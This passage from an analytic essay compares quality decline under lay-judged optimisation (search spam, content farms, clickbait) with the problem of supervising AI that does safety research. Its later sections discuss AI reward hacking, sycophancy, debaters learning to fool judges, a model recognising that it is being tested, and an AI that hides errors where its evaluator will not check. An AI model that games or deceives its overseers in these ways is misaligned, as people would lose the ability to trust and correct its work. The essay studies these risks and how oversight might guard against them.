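In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked search results for 7,392 product queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", between August 2022 and September 2023. Affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when it sends a customer to a shop, appeared on 29 per cent of the pages they retrieved from Google, 42 per cent of those from Bing and 41 per cent of those from DuckDuckGo. The figure was 18 per cent for a simple research search engine, which websites have little reason to target. It was 2.35 per cent across the whole collection of web pages that engine searches, but most of those pages were not product reviews.

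Pages closer to the top of the results had more affiliate links, on average, and more repetitive text. Across the top 20 positions, the correlation between position and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, but the researchers could not use these features to predict where an individual page would rank.

Google's changes to its ranking system reduced spam, though sites with many affiliate links tended to recover between updates. Bing improved more from a worse starting point. At the 95th percentile, the number of affiliate links on a page fell by almost 70 per cent between February and August 2023. Over the year, however, the pages' vocabulary became less varied on all the search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues take this as a sign that quality may not have improved, but the evidence is weak because their measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words,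 tends to fall as a text gets longer.

These results favour the explanation that websites manipulated search rankings, encouraged by commissions. The websites were optimising for a search engine's formula, and users had been complaining about the search results. The case is therefore closer to the image generator that raised its CLIP score while making pictures people would like less. Product reviews could still mislead satisfied readers, since someone who buys a recommended drill seldom tests the alternatives. The study did not ask readers or product testers to rate the pages, so it cannot show whether this happened.

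Schultheiß, Häußler and Lewandowski (2022), in *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?*, compared lay and expert opinions of German health pages. They asked 50 laypeople and 11 medical librarians to rate pages that software had classified as clearly optimised for search engines or clearly not. On a scale from 0 to 100, laypeople gave the optimised pages 69.7 for expertise and the others 75.8, while the librarians gave them 67.1 and 77.0. The optimised pages still ranked higher in Google's results, at position 35 on average compared with 41.

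If lay taste had driven the optimisation, laypeople should have preferred the optimised pages, but the evidence on this is modest. Of the seven qualities that both groups rated, only expertise differed significantly between the two kinds of page (p = 0.044), and seven independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 30 per cent of the time. Laypeople may also have been responding to reputation, since many of the non-optimised pages came from clinics and public bodies, and laypeople often commented on who ran a site. Eleven librarians are too few to show that experts and laypeople agree.

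AI systems now choose sources too, and websites can adapt to what they select. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this over 20 rounds in six subject areas, including shopping, news and debate. In each round, one AI model ranked documents competing to answer a query. The researchers identified the five features, such as length or number of headings, that best distinguished the top tenth, and a second model rewrote just under a third of the remaining documents to match the top tenth on those features. A third model judged quality.

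The features of successful documents became a poorer guide to quality in all six areas. For general web pages, the correlation between those features and quality fell from 0.20 to 0.10. When the researchers tested three of the areas with randomly chosen features as the target, the decline was smaller or absent, so rewriting alone did not explain it. But average quality hardly changed in several areas, and it rose in shopping. A ranking can therefore become a less reliable sign of quality, as Goodhart's law predicts, without making the documents worse.

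Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, found something similar when they added well-written AI pages, designed to rank highly, to a collection of documents. These pages made up 67 per cent of the collection and more than 80 per cent of the search results. The accuracy of answers based on those results stayed stable, but the sources became less diverse, a change that a test of accuracy would not detect.

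He and Govindan found that 13.6 per cent of the sites in Bing's results for how-to queries in 2025 consisted mostly of AI text. These sites had a median position of 12, compared with 11 for other sites. Bing's ranking system may have failed to distinguish the two groups, or the AI sites may have been about as useful as the others. Without ratings from readers and experts, the figures support the claim that entering the market is cheap but do not show that quality fell.

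### Content farms and Google's 2011 change

Content farms were companies that published huge numbers of cheap articles on subjects people searched for. *Google tweaks search to punish 'low-quality' sites* (2011) quotes a description of these articles as "ultimately designed to show display ads and rank highly". In an interview quoted by Search Engine Land, Google's engineers said that the spam problem had shifted from gibberish to shallow content that was more like written prose.

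*Google cuts its content farm subsidy* (Weintraub, 2011) reports that a change Google introduced in February 2011, later known as Panda, noticeably affected 11.8 per cent of searches. To decide what counted as low quality, Google showed websites to outside testers and asked, for example, whether they would give a site their credit card details or give their children medicine it prescribed. *Search Engines Are Winning the War on Content Farms* (Search Engine Watch, 2012) quotes a Google engineer saying that the results overlapped by 84 per cent with the sites that Chrome users had chosen to block. Google had not used the blocking data to design the change, so this was a partly independent check, although people who install a blocking tool are probably more easily annoyed than most.

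In March and August 2011, Richard McCreadie, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, examined 50 searches that content farms were known to target. He hired people to identify uninformative sites that seemed to exist mainly to show adverts. In March, a search for how to train for a marathon returned pages of generic advice, such as to buy good running shoes. By August, those pages had left the top ten on Google and Bing, and Runner's World magazine appeared near the top. New Scientist, which had commissioned the research, reported similar trends across the 50 searches but gave few other details, as McGee notes in *Google & Bing Have "Won A Major Victory" Over Content Farms*. The March results also came after the first version of Panda, so the study has no baseline from before that update.

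By late April, traffic to the websites of Demand Media, a leading content farm company, had fallen by 40 per cent, according to Search Engine Watch. The fall shows how much the company had depended on its position in search results, but it does not measure the quality of its articles.

Advertising and ranking manipulation explain this case better than optimisation past lay judges. People visited the pages because Google listed them, and advertisers paid for the visits. When Google asked people about the sites, their answers helped it identify the bad ones. The ranking system was at fault, and better use of human judgement apparently reduced the problem.

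### Clickbait headlines

To optimise headlines, editors at the website Upworthy wrote several combinations of headline and picture for each article, showed them to different visitors and recorded the clicks. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) counts 32,488 such tests between January 2013 and April 2015, with more than 538 million views and 8 million clicks. The typical test compared four versions and received 201 clicks from 14,342 views.

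*LOLA* (2024) points out that visitors chose before they could see the article, so its contents had no effect on the result. The selection was also noisy. If four equally good versions each received about 50 clicks on average, the winner would typically get about 57 by luck alone. The tests could therefore find headlines that attracted many more clicks, but they were less reliable at detecting small improvements and did not measure satisfaction.

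Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) explains that posts with clickbait headlines got many clicks, so Facebook's system showed them to more people. When Facebook surveyed people, however, 80 per cent of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. *Diving Deep into Clickbaits* (2017) describes an experiment on 2,057 American adults in which clickbait headlines on political articles, such as ones phrased as questions, drew more negative reactions than traditional headlines.

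PBS's *Facebook continues to battle click-bait* (2014) reports that users left clickbait articles shortly after opening them. This suggests that the articles disappointed them despite the clicks, and that people who tell surveys they prefer sober headlines aren't just trying to sound respectable. Facebook began showing fewer posts that users clicked on and quickly left. Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) says that this helped, but that publishers were still relying on clickbait two years later and users were still complaining.

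This pattern fits advertising funding, because people clicked more on content that they judged unfavourably on reflection. As with the sycophantic ChatGPT update, the system rewarded an early reaction that people later revised. But readers notice that an article is disappointing within seconds of opening it, so Facebook could use their behaviour to correct its system.

### Data for a clean test

User complaints suggest which way lay approval was moving in these older cases, but nobody tracked it alongside expert ratings. A clean test would use a random sample of works from several years and the most popular works of each year. The same lay judges would rate all the works after reading or listening to them in full. Experts from different backgrounds would rate the same works without knowing their dates, makers or sales. The researchers would also need to remove fake purchases and plays, and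 to follow individual sellers or AI models over time, so that an influx of weak newcomers did not look like a decline in everyone's work.

Even if approval rose and expert ratings fell, a change in fashion or in the models' training data could be responsible. The researchers would therefore need to compare markets where lay judges had more influence over selection with markets where they had less, such as a platform that promoted works according to buyers' ratings and a similar one that did not. They would need about 400 works from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in expert ratings of a fifth of a standard deviation, and more if the experts often disagreed.

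None of the markets considered so far has provided all of this evidence. The e-book studies follow buyers' behaviour over several years but have no expert ratings, while the health-page study has both lay and expert ratings but from only one date. Wen and colleagues' experiment came closest to the required pattern, but it took place in a laboratory. Search results may be the easiest real market to test, because Bevendorff and colleagues archived the pages they retrieved. Shoppers and professional product testers could rate a random sample of pages from August 2022 and September 2023 without knowing the date of each page, although one year may be too short for a slow decline to show.

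## How far the comparison with supervising AI holds

A company that uses AI for safety research has to decide which results to believe, much as a reader has to decide which novels to buy. The fourth premise treats these two positions as the same.

### The worry about supervision

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) gives an early version of the worry. It separates goals people can easily measure from goals they can't. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. She cannot use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because she would have no quick way to check whether she had succeeded.

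Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. A police force, for example, might reduce complaints and make the public feel safer by hiding its own failures. People would fix the early problems as they noticed them, but the fixes would eventually become too complicated for people to understand, and there might never be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

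In the discussion below the essay, Christiano imagines developers training AI systems to produce outcomes that people would rate as acceptable on video. He thinks the videos could still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the problem would involve facts that people couldn't understand. Carl Shulman replies that he doubts such a state would last. He expects people with fairly trustworthy AI to use it to build more trustworthy AI, and to reverse harms such as news feeds that maximise clicks. Christiano's median forecast was that people would avoid catastrophe.

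*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about. It argues that human institutions already find easy-to-measure goals easier to pursue, so the scenario depends on machine learning making that imbalance much larger. Generated media offer a small test of whether machine learning does this, because the same buyers choose between human and AI works.

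Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) considers a narrower problem. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and AI may soon do much of it. Carlsmith lists three ways in which evaluating that work could fail even if the AI is not plotting against anyone. The work may play to the evaluator's biases (sycophancy), the AI may cheat, for instance by bypassing the tests that its code should pass (reward hacking), or evaluators may have no idea how to assess the work.

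The argument from media is mainly about sycophancy in this broad sense. Some writers on alignment forums go further and expect that, wherever results are hard to check, training will favour work that appeals to evaluators' predictable biases. The same AI could then make real breakthroughs in fields where results are easy to check and produce plausible rubbish in alignment research.

### Sandwiching and the bookshop

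Ajeya Cotra's sandwiching design lets researchers study this problem while experts can still catch the mistakes. The name refers to a model whose ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. In Cotra's example, which Bowman and colleagues repeat, a language model has read far more medical research than any one doctor, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training try to make it give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. When they are satisfied, doctors check the result against a model that the doctors have supervised. The researchers then repeat the process with other methods of supervision, hoping to find one so reliable that they no longer need the doctors.

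| Role | Sandwiching experiment | Generated fiction | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the work | A capable but unreliable model | A language model and the person selling its output | An AI research agent |
| Judges the work | Non-experts who want a correct result | Readers who mostly want to enjoy themselves | Researchers at an AI company |
| Checks the judges | Experts, at the end | Editors or trained writers, if anyone asks them | Possibly nobody |

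People who buy fiction rarely make the effort to overcome their ignorance that non-experts make in a sandwiching experiment. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' trial asked the assistant for separate facts before asking for an answer, restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself, and demanded quotations that they could find in the text. The blind reading tests therefore correspond to the stage at which sandwiching researchers measure how well people do unaided, and supervisors should be able to improve on that baseline.

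The trial was also easier than real supervision. Participants were told the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. The researchers excluded one person from each of the two tasks for outperforming the AI without its help. Even with feedback on every question, participants could be confidently wrong. When their pooled answers to exam questions reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, they were right 81 per cent of the time.

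The assistant was more useful for questions of fact than for questions of interpretation, which are the closest to judging a novel. It was more likely to invent details or overstate weak evidence when asked about a story's message.

### Where supervisors are better placed than buyers

A reader who prefers a sentimental story to a restrained one may not be making a mistake. But a supervisor who accepts a false result is making one, and later evidence may prove it. Some of what looks like poor judgement in the media market therefore has no counterpart in supervision, and to that extent the market makes supervision look less reliable than it is.

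But Wen and colleagues' models misled evaluators, and crowd workers missed translation errors, even though both tasks had right answers. Safety research also involves judgements whose answers nobody can look up. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether the next real model will be dangerous. Experts may disagree about this question as widely as critics do about a novel, even though it has a right answer.

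Supervisors also know where the work came from. Buyers of unlabelled books usually don't, and when books are labelled, buyers' reactions mix a dislike of AI with a judgement of quality. Knowing the source helps a supervisor decide how far to trust the work. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes an alibi partly because the suspect could hardly have invented so much consistent detail, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

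Supervisors can judge the process as well as the result. For example, they could train an AI on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the results to estimate how far to trust it on problems they cannot mark. A buyer cannot run such a test on the author of a gardening manual.

Knowing the source helps only if people act on it. Fahn and Li, writing for the University of Hong Kong, point out that length and polish used to be rough signs of effort, but AI has made both easy to produce. Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a partial refund in 2025 after a 237-page report was found to contain apparent AI errors, including references to nonexistent papers. Buyers' dislike of AI authorship at least slows the spread of generated works, whatever their quality. A company waiting for its AI to finish a piece of research has no such reluctance, so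 the comparison with the market may make supervision look safer than it is.

### Where supervisors are worse placed

A reader who is disappointed by generated novels can go back to human ones, and the contrast may show her what the generated ones lacked. A company supervising its own AI often has to choose among the outputs of one model, and comparing them will not reveal a fault they all share. However, the company could ask a rival's AI to check the work, and unlike a reader, it can retrain its own model. The lack of competition may also matter less than this contrast suggests, because competition did little to improve quality in the laboratory market where buyers could not assess what they received.

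Shared faults matter more in safety research because a decision to release an AI system combines evidence from many studies, which a person buying one novel never has to do. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and would all miss the flaw if it were, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect this correlation to be worse when AI does the research, because copies of one model share their weights and training. A supervisor could assess each study fairly and still be far too confident in the combined evidence.

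Superhuman research may also have no experts to check the judges. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if someone broke the task into small parts and AI systems debated it for them. Human physicists might be just as unable to judge superhuman physics.

He replies that developers don't need to begin there. They first need AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, who can in principle judge work at that level. Once developers can trust such AI, it can help with the harder problems. This makes the lack of experts less serious at the start, but it does not remove the difficulty. Specialists already disagree about which alignment research is any good. They can also usually assume that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, and they may have less reason to assume this about an AI.

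The consequences of a mistake differ too. A reader who chooses a bad novel has lost a little money and a few evenings. Science often recovers from its mistakes as well, though more slowly. Bowkis and colleagues recount that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity made them give up the idea. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

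A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that revenue eventually shows whether research to make AI more capable has worked, while people can assess alignment only by judgement that may be faulty. This is a strong reason to think the media market is too mild a comparison for safety decisions, but it doesn't apply to most of what AI does at work. Bad code crashes and a bad advertising campaign loses money, so mistakes like these may come to light more reliably than faults in a novel.

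The last difference is that an AI may have a model of its judge. When a publisher generates a hundred openings and picks the one readers like best, the choice exploits the readers' blind spots, but none of the openings was written with that aim. A capable AI could work out what its evaluator would check and put its errors elsewhere. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee's code, where a review that catches every innocent bug may still miss one the employee hid on purpose.

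Human makers also adapt their work to who they expect will judge it. In an experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people wrote captions for a bonus that depended on their grade. Some expected ChatGPT to grade them, and others expected a person. ChatGPT graded every caption, and it gave higher marks on average to the people who had expected a human judge.

Selection can also do damage when nothing models the judge. Wen and colleagues' small models became more misleading under ordinary training, though they need not have intended it, so the difference is partly one of degree. But blind selection needs many attempts to find a weakness, and the rejected attempts leave a record that someone could study. An AI that understood its evaluator could succeed at the first attempt and adjust when the evaluator changed the test. The market for novels has nothing comparable, so evidence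 from it probably understates this risk.

Errors can also escape review for the more innocent reason that people do not expect them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that builds a test for deceptive behaviour and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model taking the test could read the name and realise it was being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer probably would not look for it.

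### Debate as a way to help a weak judge

Buyers mostly choose alone, while supervisors can have AI systems argue, criticise and gather evidence for them. If this help works well, the evidence from unaided lay judges greatly understates how well people can supervise AI.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, with three turns each and up to 100 words a turn. Each participant chose a claim before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the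 subject.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one claim, which might be false, and the participant could ask it questions. This resembles listening to a salesman. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement from debate is less impressive than it looks. Participants began below 50 per cent, so people who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have improved by almost nine points. The percentages imply that this group had about 92 people, so the final figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The debate clearly weakened some false beliefs, but the result does not show that individual judges were better than chance afterwards.

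Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the researchers combined the judges' answers in groups and gave more weight to confident judges. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

The debate had to come before the vote because majority voting raises accuracy when judges are usually right and lowers it when they are usually wrong. With three judges who make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time if each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, but only 37 per cent of the time if each is right 41 per cent of the time.

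*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern earlier, on a subject about which people had strong opinions. Debate made people 6.9 percentage points more accurate about COVID-19 claims, while advice from a single AI made them 1.3 points less accurate. Debate may therefore help most when people start with a mistaken belief and someone argues the other side. A lay reader who likes florid prose could be in that position, although there would be no right answer to settle the argument.

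Developers would prefer AI judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues found mixed results when weaker models took the human role. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people themselves.

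### When criticism helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for such uneven results. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a second copy of it, the critic, argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker model then judged the solution, and its score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with a version in which only the solver spoke, adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, although one of these gained only 7 points with simpler instructions. The other two pairs gained nothing.

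In the successful pairs, the improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. This error matters most in training, because rewarding wrong solutions trains the model to produce flawed work. In these pairs the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. These two differences occurred together, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

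The critic's claims need checking, which suggests that lay readers would gain more from objections they can verify, such as a redundant last line, than from a complaint about a lack of restraint. Elasky and colleagues did not test creative writing or other work without a definite answer, and they consider it an open question whether their findings would apply there.

Help can also make judges less careful. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people without training in fact-checking to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1 per cent of the time, a majority vote 80.6 per cent and an AI fact-checker 87.7 per cent. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, people were right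 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

The researchers then tried ten ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Showing them only the search results and quotations the AI had found worked better, and overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. But as the raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made their judgements worse.

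Fahn and Li describe a related danger in offices, where people check work less carefully once they believe an algorithm has already checked it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a tiny example of how shared advice may affect experts. Four people used the same AI critique to rate a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely because the critique clarified the paper's merits, or only because it anchored them to the same opinion.

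These experiments measured whether help improves a judge's verdicts. A model trained on the improved verdicts can still learn to exploit whatever weakness remains. Carro and colleagues review two recent studies that trained models through debate. In one, the models became more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to fool the judge. The other found less reward hacking than under ordinary training on AI feedback. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which stronger models became better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise, so progress in AI may not favour either the critic or the model being criticised.

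### Proof as a substitute for judgement

Mathematics is a case where a weak judge can rely on a complete check. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If any step fails, the whole proof fails, however convincing it looks.

Lean is software that checks formal proofs, so a person who cannot follow a proof can still find out whether it is valid. Making an invalid proof more persuasive does not help it pass, so training an AI to satisfy Lean makes it better at proving theorems. During 2026, AI systems have proved results that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and Lean has checked several of the proofs. This suggests that poor human judgement does not always limit what people can safely get from AI.

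Somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement being checked expresses what people wanted to know. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is a perfect square, which is true only because no such numbers exist. A comment on Bowkis and colleagues' paper gives an example from aviation, where aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers had to ask whether they had specified the right thing, which they could not find out by checking the autopilots against the specification.

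A valid proof may also be long, ugly and useless for understanding why the theorem is true. The checker doesn't test for brevity, elegance or insight, so an AI trained only on validity could neglect them, just as a teacher with a bonus for test scores might neglect curiosity. Mathematicians would then be in the same position as expert readers, though they would at least know that the result is correct.

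Most work is harder to check than a Lean proof but easier to check than a novel. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. Ordinary science relies on experiments, predictions and mathematics, and has a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think about the arguments, and they have a much weaker record of settling disputes.

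Parts of alignment research already resemble trying to raise a score. Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce misbehaviour in other models. The agents' best method for reducing deception raised scores on safety tests without making the model less capable, and it outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model four and a half times as large and in a separate audit that used longer conversations. These extra tests matter because a score on a safety test is a proxy. A partial check risks the problem that Wen and colleagues found with programs that passed only the simplest tests.

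The comparison with lay buyers is therefore strongest for conceptual research, where no experiment or proof can refute a persuasive mistake. Carlsmith hopes that AI can first do much of the research that people can check, and that some of it will produce better ways to evaluate the rest. But Bowkis and colleagues explain that developers cannot directly measure whether an AI that performs well on checkable work will also do well on work that nobody can evaluate.

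Fiction and translation would suit experiments on this problem, since trained writers and bilingual readers can make the judgments that lay readers can't. An experimenter could give lay readers two passages with an AI critique of each, and see whether their choices moved closer to those of experts who had not seen the critiques. The experimenter could then train a model on the assisted readers' choices and ask the experts whether its writing had improved. If it had, the critiques would have remained useful when a model was optimised on the choices they informed, as they would need to for supervising more advanced AI.
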